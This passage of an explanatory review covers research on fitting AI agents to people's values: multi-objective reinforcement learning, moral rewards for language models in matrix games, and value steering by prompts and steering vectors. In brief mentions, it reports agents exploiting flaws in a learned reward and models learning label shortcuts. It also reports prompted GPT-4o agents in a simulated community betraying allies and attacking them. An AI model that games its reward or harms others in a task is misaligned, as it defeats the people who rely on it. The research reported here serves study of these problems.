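
where R is the total reward along a trajectory. If one trajectory totals 3 for professionalism and the other 2, the model expects people to call the first more professional 73% of the time. Whenever the answers differ from the predictions, training adjusts the rewards. For the question about overall preference, R is the weighted sum of all the values, so those answers adjust the weights as well.

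### The training loop

Before the agent starts to play, the algorithm fits an initial set of rewards and groups to a fixed collection of comparisons. The main loop begins once the rewards and groups predict at least 85% of the answers.

At each move, the agent acts on the weights of a randomly chosen group. At regular intervals, some of the people compare new pairs of trajectories from the agent's play. The algorithm then reassigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, and adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the new answers. It merges two groups if their weights become nearly the same. The algorithm gives the meaning of the values priority over the weights, because otherwise it could explain someone's choices with a distorted definition of professionalism and a weight that compensates for it.

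The rewards of all the stored moves are now out of date, so the algorithm recalculates them. Envelope Q-learning trains the policy on the stored moves after every step of play, and the cycle starts again.

Three measures describe the result. Two of them use *discordance*, d, the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings put in a different order. *Coherence* is how well the learned meaning of a value matches what the n people mean by it:

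coherence = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(learned ranking for the value, person j's ranking for the value).

*Representativeness* is how well each person's group matches that person's overall preferences:

representativeness = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(ranking of person j's group, person j's overall ranking).

Both are 1 when every comparison matches. They concern judgements, though, and say nothing about how well the agent plays. For that, the researchers use *maximum utility loss*. In its standard form, it takes the best score that any policy could achieve for some weights w, subtracts the best score among the learned policies, and reports the largest such gap:

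maximum utility loss = max over w of [ max over v in F\* of w · v − max over v in F of w · v ],

where F\* contains the value totals of the policies on the true Pareto front and F those of the learned policies. A loss of 0 means that for every possible set of weights, one of the learned policies is as good as any.

### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P in two small simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter must rescue people and put out a fire, and the two values are professionalism and proximity, which here means saving lives above all else. This world has 400 possible states and five actions. Finding out more about the building scores 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity, while attacking the fire without preparing the equipment scores 0.3 for professionalism and 0.7 for proximity. In the other world, a car crosses a road grid with pedestrians and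 bumps, and the values are achievement, safety and comfort.

The people are simulated too. The researchers first trained an Envelope Q-learning agent on the true rewards and kept sets of weights that led to different policies on the front. The firefighter task had five such sets, each shared by three people, for a total of 15 people. The car grid had 14 sets, each shared by two people, for a total of 28.

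The comparison includes two other methods. PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia published in 2024, also learns a reward vector and a weight-conditioned policy from comparisons, but has no groups, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues matched each person to one of a set of evenly spaced weights. SVSL, their own earlier method, learns the rewards and groups from the fixed collection of comparisons alone, and an agent then trains on those rewards. The averages over ten runs are these:

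| Environment and method | Representativeness | Utility loss, all candidate weights | Utility loss, only the groups' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, SVSL | 0.915 | 45.118 | 46.653 |
| Firefighter, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.670 | 1.240 |
| Firefighter, SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| Car, SVSL | 0.771 | 14.763 | 18.562 |
| Car, PbMORL | 0.890 | 1.102 | 1.784 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 0.908 | 1.152 | 1.522 |

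SVSL-P clearly does best with the firefighter. The published size of the true front implies that the best policies score at least 6.4 points in total on one of the values, so a loss of 0.117 is probably about 2% of the points a person could have had. SVSL-P found four or five groups among the five kinds of people, while PbMORL usually found only two.

The last column matters more to the people, since it counts only the policies they would get. Here SVSL-P's lead over PbMORL is larger in the firefighter task (0.174 against 1.240). SVSL-P is also slightly ahead in the car grid, but losses there vary so much between runs that the two methods are hard to tell apart. Coherence is also lower in the car grid. For comfort it is 0.748, so the learned definition of comfort does not match the simulated people's judgments on about a quarter of the pairs, even though they all mean the same thing by it.

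### Good predictions and a useless firefighter

In the table, SVSL with the firefighter predicts 91.5% of people's overall preferences, nearly as many as PbMORL, yet its utility loss is about 45 points. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, and a pointless action, such as preparing equipment that is already prepared, loses the agent a point on both values. So the agent must have spent most of each episode incapacitated or taking pointless actions.

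A reward model can be quite good at ranking the trajectories it was trained on and still be badly wrong about others. An agent that maximizes this reward will find behavior that the model scores too highly. SVSL-P therefore collects comparisons of the agent's own play. If the agent starts preparing its equipment over and over, people see trajectories in which it does so, and their answers lower the reward for that behavior.

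The same row suggests that a high representativeness score is easy to get. SVSL always sorted the people in the firefighter environment into two groups, and these ranked only 16% of the trajectory pairs differently. With SVSL-P, the two most similar groups differed on 5%. Most pairs evidently don't distinguish between value systems, partly because a fifth of the trajectories in the fixed collection came from random play, and almost any set of weights will prefer a competent rescue to aimless wandering. A method could therefore score above 0.9 while missing most of what distinguishes people, so the gap between 0.922 and 0.968 is more impressive than it looks.

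### From simulated people to real ones

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report some weaknesses in their method. On average, only 47.1% of the firefighter groups' weights gave a policy exactly on the true front (40.8% for PbMORL), though the rest were usually close. In some runs, two groups with different value systems got the same policy, which can happen when the difference in weights is too small to change any choice. The number of groups also varied between runs.

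A bigger concern is that real people may not share a single definition of each value or have fixed weights, as the simulated people do. The crowdworkers whom Ammanabrolu and colleagues recruited often disagreed with the Jiminy Cricket annotators even about whether an act was good or bad. If two people disagree about whether taking a lantern from an empty house is dishonest, one reward for honesty cannot be right for both. The algorithm would either learn a compromise or treat the disagreement as a difference in weights, and then give one of them an agent that doesn't match their values in other scenes.

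The number of questions is another obstacle. In the published settings for the firefighter, 11 of the 15 people each compare 300 pairs every 500 moves for 200,000 moves, an average of 88,000 pairs per person, with three answers per pair. At ten seconds an answer, each person would need more than 700 hours. By comparison, Shi's participants gave about a thousand ratings each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their method as less demanding than PbMORL. It is in one respect, because people answer only for themselves, whereas PbMORL needs someone who can answer on behalf of any set of weights. They also say real use would require fewer questions.

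They also did not test the finished policy on anyone new, since the held-out comparisons came from the same simulated people as the training data. Serving a new person should in principle take little extra work, because a few dozen comparisons might be enough to find the right group and the policy needs no further training. That is the main advantage of this design over training an agent for each person, so it would have been worth leaving a few simulated people out of training and adding them at the end.

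Even so, unlike HuMAL and Patronus, SVSL-P uses one policy to serve people with different values. Its firefighter task has only 400 states, though, and text adventures have vastly more.

### A balance that no weights select

Weighted sums have a further limit that more training wouldn't remove. Suppose a game allows only three policies, with these totals for points and honesty:

| Policy | Points | Honesty |
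|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 10 | 0 |
| Saintly | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

The ruthless, saintly and balanced policies are all on the Pareto front. The balanced policy beats the ruthless one on honesty and the saintly one on points, so neither dominates it. Many people would choose it. But if w is the weight on points and 1 − w is the weight on honesty, the ruthless policy scores 10w, the saintly policy scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and the balanced policy never has the highest score. As w increases from 0 to 1, the agent switches directly from the saintly policy to the ruthless one.

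An agent that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to play ruthlessly for points or strictly for honesty averages 5 on each, which beats the balanced policy on both. A defender of weighted sums could therefore argue that the balanced policy isn't worth having. That argument is good for someone who cares about averages over hundreds of games, but poor for someone who wants a decent result in a single game, because each game still sacrifices either honesty or points.

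Other ways of combining the values do select the balanced policy. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that scores a policy by its worst value or by how many values exceed a threshold. The balanced policy's worst value is 4, while each extreme policy's is 0. With a threshold of 3, the balanced policy passes on both values and each extreme policy passes on one. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes transforming each value before adding them up. For example, with square roots and equal weights, the balanced policy scores 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme policy scores only 3.16, because the tenth point on a value adds less than the first.

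These rules are harder to learn because the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose an agent that maximises its worst value has one choice left, between 4 more points and 4 more honesty. If its totals are 4 for points and 0 for honesty, it should choose honesty. If the totals are reversed, it should choose points. The room and the options are the same in both cases, so a Q-value based only on them can't be right for both. The agent has to track its running totals, which multiplies the number of situations it must learn about. With a weighted sum, what the agent has already earned doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. This is a large part of why researchers keep using weights.

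Adding up rewards is also a moral position. In the companion paper *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) say they take a consequentialist view, which judges actions by their outcomes. When rewards are added up, enough small kindnesses make up for a murder. A player who thinks nothing can make up for a murder would object no matter how the values were weighted.

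We don't know how often real people want something that no weights can select, and these experiments couldn't have shown it. Yang and colleagues made sure that weights could select every point on the front in one of their test domains, and they designed the fruit tree so that every leaf is best for some weights. The simulated people in SVSL-P were all given weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes more generally that combining objectives into one reward may limit how much of the front an agent explores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest next studying value systems that are non-linear or depend on context.

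### People who put one value first

Some people don't trade off their values at all. They want the agent to be as safe as possible, and to consider comfort only when choosing between equally safe options. This is a *lexicographic* order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Weights can represent this order too.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any finite environment. The proof relies on the most an agent can gain in the game by giving up one unit of honesty. If that is 50 points, then any weight on honesty more than 50 times the weight on points will stop the agent from making that trade or any that gains it less. With three or more values, the same argument applies one value at a time.

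However, the weights only work for the game in question. In a game where a lie can earn 500 points, an agent with the same weights would lie. Someone who puts honesty first would therefore have to give a weight-conditioned policy different weights in different games.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method for designing environments. The 2023 version describes the procedure, in which the designer first computes every policy that is best for some set of positive weights, then picks the one that comes first in the person's order of values. The designer then uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the rest. An ordinary agent trained on the weighted reward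 will learn the chosen policy, provided its learning method finds the optimum.

Their example is the car grid that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later borrowed. The car gains 14 points of achievement for arriving and loses one for each other move. It also loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for hitting a bump. A policy that maximizes only achievement totals 10 for achievement, but −20 and −7.5 for the other two values. When safety comes first, comfort second and achievement last, the best policy arrives without hitting anything and totals 6 for achievement and 0 for the others. The weights that produce this policy are 1 for achievement and only 0.75 and 0.55 for the two values that outrank it, because the penalties for hitting things are already large in this grid. A weight reflects the scale of the rewards as well as the importance of the value, so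 one can't read a person's priorities directly from the weights.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the computing time in an artificial grid world with one dimension for each value. With seven positions per dimension, the computation took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Most settings with more than seven values took over ten hours. Five moral foundations plus the game's points would make six values, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a text adventure, where nobody can list all the states.

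Almost all of that time goes into computing the set of candidate policies, which is the same for everyone. Picking the right policy for another person's order of values takes a few thousandths of a second. In a small environment, the set can therefore serve many people without a network, whose policy might not change with the value weights or might be slightly off the front.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that the end doesn't justify the means, so they require at least one other value to outrank achievement, the agent's own goal. This is sensible for a car among pedestrians, but in a text adventure it would rule out the player who sees the lizard as an obstacle and wants the points.

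## Language models rewarded for different moral theories in two-player games

Agents trained with Envelope Q-learning begin with no knowledge of language or people. A language model has already learned about both from its training text, so a moral reward in one small game might teach it a value that it then applies elsewhere. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this idea with a game simple enough to work out by hand what each moral theory recommends.

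### What each reward recommends

The game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they score points as follows:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, opponent 4 |
| Agent defects | Agent 4, opponent 0 | 1 each |

Defecting always earns the agent one extra point, whether the opponent cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). It also lowers the opponent's score by three points. If both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The same players play repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's previous move.

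Tennant and colleagues train their agents on *intrinsic rewards*, which they calculate from a moral rule instead of taking them from the game's score. Unlike in reward shaping, a moral reward can replace the game's points entirely. The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The deontological reward is −3 if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. A mixed reward combines the agent's own points with the deontological penalty.

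Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates this round. The expected selfish and utilitarian rewards are then:

selfish: 3q for cooperating, 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 for defecting

utilitarian: 6q + 4(1 − q) = 2q + 4 for cooperating, 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2q + 2 for defecting.

The gap between the two moves is the same for every q, so the agent doesn't need to guess what the opponent will do. Adding the penalty where it applies gives the better move in each case and its margin:

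| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Deontological | Cooperate, by 3 | No preference |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Mixed | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The mixed reward recommends copying the opponent's last move, a well-known strategy called *tit for tat*.

Another possible reward is the agent's own points, plus w times the opponent's points, minus a penalty ξ for defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3, so the agent should cooperate after the opponent defects if 3w > 1, and after the opponent cooperates if 3w + ξ > 1. Ties aside, any non-negative w and ξ therefore lead to one of three policies: always defect, always cooperate, or copy the opponent's last move. For example, someone who values the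 opponent's points at 40% of their own gets the same agent as a utilitarian.

These calculations cover one round at a time. Against an opponent who plays tit for tat, an agent that defects gains a point now, but the opponent defects in the next round. If the agent then goes back to cooperating, it earns 0 in that round instead of 3. A selfish player who values the next round's points more than a third as much as this round's should therefore cooperate.

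### What the model learned

The agent is Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. Its prompt contains the table of points and both players' last moves. The model must answer "action1", which means cooperate, or "action2", which means defect, and it loses 6 points for any other answer. The prompt never names the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model can't just repeat what its training data contained about the game.

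Tennant and colleagues trained the model with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded answers more likely in small steps. To save memory, they used LoRA, which keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds each against a tit-for-tat opponent, and they repeated the training for each reward with five random seeds. They also trained agents against opponents that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected, and against a second model that was learning at the same time.

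They plot most of the action rates instead of listing them, but describe the main results against tit for tat:

| Reward | Behaviour by the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects nearly 100% of the time |
| Deontological | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
| Utilitarian | Reaches mutual cooperation |
| Mixed | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

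All four results fit the single-round calculation. The prompt was the same every time and asked for the highest possible score, so the moral agents learned to act against their instructions.

Tennant and colleagues describe the selfish result as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. The result is a little odd because steady defection against tit for tat earns 1 point per round and steady cooperation earns 3, so a player who cared about later rounds would switch to cooperating. The training probably scored each answer only by that round's points, so the agent never learned that defecting has later consequences.

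In slides about the experiment, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) call the mixed agent's behaviour a "50%-50%" strategy. An agent that chose its moves by coin toss would produce this figure, but so would one that copied its opponent's previous move. Every episode starts from a random previous round. If both players copy each other, two cooperators keep cooperating, two defectors keep defecting, and a mismatched pair take turns, so on average each player cooperates half the time.

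After the opponent defects, the deontological reward is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so the moral rule doesn't determine that move. In later tests against a random opponent, the deontological agent mostly defected after a defection. It probably cooperated so much during training because a tit-for-tat opponent keeps cooperating with a cooperative agent, so it rarely saw a defection. A person's stated values will also leave some choices open, and their agent will then follow whatever habits it has.

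When two models learned against each other, the selfish and deontological results were similar, while the utilitarian and mixed agents defected slightly more. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes initially cooperative language models opportunistic in such games. They adapted a training method that accounts for how the opponent learns. Their agents earned more in total and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents.

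The utilitarian reward doesn't protect an agent from exploitation. Against an opponent who always defects, it favours cooperating every time, because the two players then get a total of 4 points instead of 2, even though all 4 go to the opponent. Most people, including many who consider themselves utilitarians, would not want an agent to represent them this way.

### Retraining a selfish model

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched them to the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. The models became more cooperative, but not as cooperative as those trained on a moral reward throughout.

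The paper attributes this to the shorter moral training. A comparison with the purely moral models at episode 500 would show whether the selfish start also had a lasting effect. There is some evidence that it did. When a prompt mentioned a game and the opponent's last move, but no points, the purely deontological model tended to reciprocate cooperation, whereas the model switched from selfish to deontological tended to reciprocate defection, as the selfish model did. In the matrix games, however, the switched models played much like the purely moral ones.

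So a trained agent can move towards different values in 2,500 rounds, without starting again from the original model. The experiment only moved agents from selfish to moral values, not from one moral theory to another or back again. Two people sharing an agent would need it to switch repeatedly. LoRA might make this easy, because a developer could keep one set of added weights per person and load the right one, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test that.

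### Four more games

To see whether the values carried over, the researchers tested the models in four other games with the same two moves but different points. They relabeled cooperating and defecting as "action3" and "action4" and had the opponent move at random. They measured *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the moral reward the model received.

The utilitarian model essentially always cooperated, whatever the points were. We can work out how such a fixed habit would score:

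| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Best utilitarian move against a random opponent | Regret from always cooperating, as a share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate | 31% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | Cooperate | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | Either | 50% |
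| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | Defect | 88% |

Tennant and colleagues report the same pattern, with less utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and more in the other three games. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that adds up both players' points from one that always cooperates. In that game, defecting yields an average total of 4 and cooperating yields 1, but the model cooperated. The researchers suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperating was always right in training.

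The deontological model had very little regret in any game by its own standard. But its rule refers only to moves, so the model can follow it in a new game without understanding that game's points. In Defective Coordination, the rule penalises a move that could earn both players 4, because the experiment still classes it as defection, though someone who hates betrayal would hardly object to it. The utilitarian model did about as well as the deontological one by the deontological standard, since an agent that always cooperates can't break the rule.

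The printed prompts for these games also contain a mistake. Each shows the new table of points but gives the last round's scores as 4 for the agent and 0 for the opponent, which is correct only in the prisoner's dilemma. If the experiments used the same wording, the models received contradictory information about how many points their moves earned.

### A value or a habit of picking one label

Tennant and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to prefer a label. When they swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the selfish model kept choosing "action2". That label now meant cooperating, so the selfish model looked very moral, while the models trained on moral rewards looked worse.

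The models behaved much as before with the new labels, which seems to be evidence against a simple habit of choosing a particular label. However, in every reported test with these labels, the cooperative action was still the one with the lower number, "action3", so a model that had learned to pick the lower number would also pass. Position also mattered. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfish model cooperated more than the moral ones.

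Other changes of wording disrupted the models' choices less. The models made similar choices when the prompt described the points in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt was a story about two flatmates who can clean or wait for the other to do it, the models' choices were closer to random, but the selfish model still leaned towards waiting and the moral models towards cleaning. The untrained model could answer the flatmate prompt with the permitted labels, but it often failed to use them in the matrix games, even when the researchers told it to follow a moral theory.

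The deontological model provides the best evidence that a model learned more than a preference for one label, because it responded differently to cooperation and defection. A preference for the lower number explains nearly all of the utilitarian model's behaviour.

More varied training would make such shortcuts harder to learn. *GIFT* (2026), which trains language models to play matrix games strategically, uses nine games and several prompt templates. It also randomly multiplies whole tables of points by −1, which turns the best outcome into the worst, so no single label is always a good choice. Its reward is unrelated to morality, but the same variation would work with a utilitarian reward.

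### Where moral theories disagree

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) argue that the training and test games are too similar to show that a model has generalised a moral theory. They instead use written dilemmas with two options, and train separate copies of Qwen3-4B for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which is about what kind of person to be.

An and Du started from 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out what each theory recommends. In one, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. Utilitarianism recommended killing him, and the other two theories recommended refusing. In another, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim, and all three theories recommended shooting. An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas, about a quarter, on which the theories disagreed. These theories, at least as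 Claude applies them, evidently do not capture why people disagree about many dilemmas.

On 50 dilemmas held back from training, the utilitarian model's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological model's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue model never improved on its starting score of 0.586. These scores compare the three theories using softmax, so 0.964 doesn't mean that 96% of the choices were utilitarian. An and Du also report each model's best test score from any point in training, which makes the results look better than they are. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

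The prisoner's dilemma separates theories even less often. After an opponent cooperates, the deontological and utilitarian rewards both favour cooperating. They differ only after the opponent defects, and even then the deontological reward doesn't penalise the move that the utilitarian reward favours. A cooperative agent paired with a tit-for-tat opponent soon stops facing defections, so the two theories may produce identical play for the rest of the game.

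The problem is clearer with a third theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples to produce a self-interested agent and a partly Kantian one. The Kantian agent gives some weight, κ, to what it would earn if everybody acted as it does. In the game used by Tennant and colleagues, universal cooperation earns 3 and universal defection earns 1, so this adds 2κ in favour of cooperating, while self-interest adds 1 − κ in favour of defecting. The agent cooperates whenever κ is above 1/3, and it then makes the same moves as a utilitarian agent.

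A strong altruist and a Kantian act alike in the prisoner's dilemma, so watching them play it would not help someone choose between them. They can act differently in other games, such as the trust game. In that game, one player may invest money, which grows, and the other then keeps it all or returns a share. Lu and colleagues explain that the altruist always invests and always gives money back, while the Kantian keeps the money if returns are so low that everyone investing would leave people worse off.

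Their self-interested and Kantian agents both endorsed saving the larger number of lives when asked about self-driving cars, but the self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk. In a pricing simulation with prompts that emphasised competition, the self-interested agent charged the competitive price and the Kantian agent charged well below it. The training included neither setting, so these results are better evidence of transfer than the matrix games, although GPT-4o is also a far more capable model than Gemma.

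### From theories to people

Each of these values required its own training run, as Sagar's profiles did, so the experiments show that one method can produce several agents. The agents also represent moral theories rather than individual people's values. Nobody rated the utilitarian agent's play or said it matched their values. A real person may care about both betrayal and total welfare, and may judge a friend's defection differently from a stranger's.

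Tennant and colleagues suggest that training a single agent on a combination of moral rewards might satisfy a wide range of people. But with fixed weights on those rewards, the agent would learn one compromise for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to follow one of the three policies, which would disappoint anyone who wanted another. To serve everyone, the model would need each person's weights as an input.

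*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a later position paper, concedes part of this, listing inflexibility and an inability to adapt to diverse users among the weaknesses of intrinsic rewards. It proposes combining these rewards with reward models learned from human preferences, so that an agent respects its user's morals on top of a fixed and visible set of values. Users would again have to supply the preferences, as Shi's participants did. In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, a talk from January 2026, Tennant also argues for a "hybrid morality" between hard rules and pure learning, and looks ahead to combining language models with formal verification.

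## Language-model agents given a value profile by prompt or steering vector

The simplest way to adapt one policy to many people is to describe each person's values in the language model's prompt, which requires no ratings or training runs. It is less clear how much the description changes the agent's behavior, and whether those changes would suit the person.

### Writing the values down

In MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues prompted one language-model agent to play "on your best behavior" and to value the wellbeing of others. That prompt would produce the same agent for everyone, so a personalized version would need to include the values of the person the agent plays for.

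Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how much asking for a value in the prompt changes a chatbot's replies. They had an older model with 13 billion parameters continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked that the response align with one of Schwartz's ten values. A classifier then checked the reply and the line before it for that value. By their counts, it detected the value 55% of the time with the plain prompt and 82% of the time with the value prompt. The rate rose from 37% to 84% for self-direction, but only from 41% to 51% for conformity. The classifier makes many mistakes (its F1 score is 66%), which may explain some of the difference between values.

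### Adding a vector to the activations

The second method works inside the model. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*. To build a *steering vector* for a value, researchers collect pairs of texts, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their activations:

v = (1/n) Σ (activations for the text with the value − activations for its partner).

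While the model writes, the program adds αv to its activations, where α sets the strength. Steering acts before the model has chosen its words, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues mixed two finished sets of probabilities. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a player can't use it with a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

A steering vector can capture more than the intended value if the example texts also differ in topic. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", and the texts with it often mentioned money and online accounts. Of the 25 most frequent words in the security texts, 22 were not among the most frequent words in the other texts. A vector built from these examples would point partly towards digital security. Jin and colleagues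 then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value while keeping the scene and sentence structure, which reduced the number of non-shared words from 22 to 8. Even so, the words closest to the new security vector included "Installing" and "/security", which look like software terms.

Their method also sets the strength automatically. A linear classifier estimates the probability that an activation e expresses the value as 1/(1 + exp(−(w · e + b))), and the steering vector v is w scaled to length 1. The program adds εv, with just enough strength to raise the estimate to a target P₀:

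ε = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w · e − b) / ‖w‖.

Suppose w · e + b is −1, so the estimate is 27%, and w has length 2. Raising the estimate to 90% requires a total of 2.2, so ε is (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. The program adds nothing if the estimate already exceeds the target or if a second classifier classifies the prompt as unrelated to the value. In a game, this could avoid much of the drawbacks of steering in scenes that don't involve the value.

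### Twenty-five agents and three factories

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to change the values of agents living in a simulated community. Each community starts with 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, an agent looks around, exchanges messages with its neighbours and acts. It can work in one of three factories, explore, do nothing or pay to create a new agent. It can also give resources away, attack someone or propose merging two factories.

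Every agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one a day and dies when it runs out. The factories' combined output is always below 25 units a day, so 25 agents can barely feed themselves even if they organise perfectly. Attacking is tempting because a failed attack costs nothing, while a successful one removes the victim and takes everything it had. The chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(attacker's resources − victim's resources))),

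so an agent with 9 units beats one with 7 units 88% of the time. A community like this should bring out differences in values, but it says little about games in which violence has a price.

GPT-4o wrote two prompts for each of Schwartz's ten values, one to raise the value and one to lower it. In the main experiment, all the agents in a community got the same prompt.

### Answers at the ends of the scale

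Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts outside the community by giving models two questionnaires, one with 57 questions and one with 40. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Medium 3, and averaged three attempts at each questionnaire. GPT-4o's scores on the longer questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 6, include these:

| Value | No value prompt | Prompt to raise it | Prompt to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
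| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Security | 4.98 | 5.96 | 1.17 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

They define *effectiveness* as the shift in the intended direction, divided by the length of the scale. It averages between 0.38 and 0.49, depending on the model and questionnaire. The highest possible average is 0.5, although a single effectiveness score can range from −1 to 1. From a starting score x, a model can rise by at most (6 − x)/5 of the scale and fall by at most (x − 1)/5. These limits add up to 1, so the average over the two prompts can't exceed 0.5. On the longer questionnaire, all three models reached at least 95% of this maximum.

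The second check, *consistency*, is the share of related values that moved in the expected direction. If a prompt raises benevolence, for example, values that go with benevolence in people should rise and values that conflict with it should fall. Consistency was between 0.47 and 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues call high. But random movements would score about 0.5, so the result gives no sign that the related values followed. A model that gave lower scores for everything after every prompt would also score about 0.5, because its mistakes on the raising prompts would balance its successes on the lowering ones.

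Even a high score would have been hard to interpret, because some prompts mention several values. For example, the prompt against self-direction tells the agent to prioritise obedience, tradition and security.

### What the agents did

When Zhang and colleagues used prompts to lower agents' benevolence or security, the community's population soon collapsed. Raising power or stimulation kept the population small, and changing conformity made almost no difference. Lowering tradition made the population surge briefly, apparently because agents accepted newcomers more readily. Each condition had only three runs, but Mistral Medium 3 showed similar patterns.

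GPT-5 counted acts of cooperation and betrayal in the logs. When the power value was raised, cooperation fell from about 90% to 70% of these acts, so the share of betrayals roughly tripled. In a community with benevolence lowered, one agent gave another a gift to strengthen their alliance and later attacked that agent with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

The researchers also estimated how close communities were to dying out when half the agents had a value prompt. They measured the gap between the population at which a community settles and the level below which it collapses. Without value prompts, the gap was 19.0 agents. It rose to 21.4 with tradition lowered, but fell to 5.4 with benevolence lowered and to 11.2 with power lowered. In one log, the agents enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand.

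A few sentences in a prompt can change how an agent behaves for weeks of simulated time. But the benevolence result is weaker evidence about values, because the prompt for lowering benevolence describes conduct. It instructs the agent to "act with indifference toward others' needs" and to focus on its own advantage, so an agent that then robs its neighbour is more or less following instructions. Tradition is a better test because neither of its prompts mentions newcomers or population growth.

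### Whether one value moves the others

A player who describes their values to an agent will probably mention two or three and expect the agent's other values to fit them. For example, someone who asks for more benevolence would be surprised if the agent then cared less about strangers. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering vectors have the structure needed to keep values consistent in this way.

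They used a finer version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values, evenly spaced. If the vectors follow the circle, two values that are k steps apart should have vectors with a similarity of cos(18° × k). This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They built vectors by several methods and correlated the actual similarities with these predictions. Four of the methods gave these results on Qwen3.5-9B:

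| How the vector is made | Correlation, original model | Correlation, instruction-tuned model | Gain on the steered value, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| Difference between separated features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Optimised to favour the right answer (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Optimised on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |

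The last column shows how much more often the model, given two answers, picked the one that expressed the steered value. The four methods score similarly on this measure, but only the first two produce vectors that resemble the circle, a difference that testing each value by itself would not reveal.

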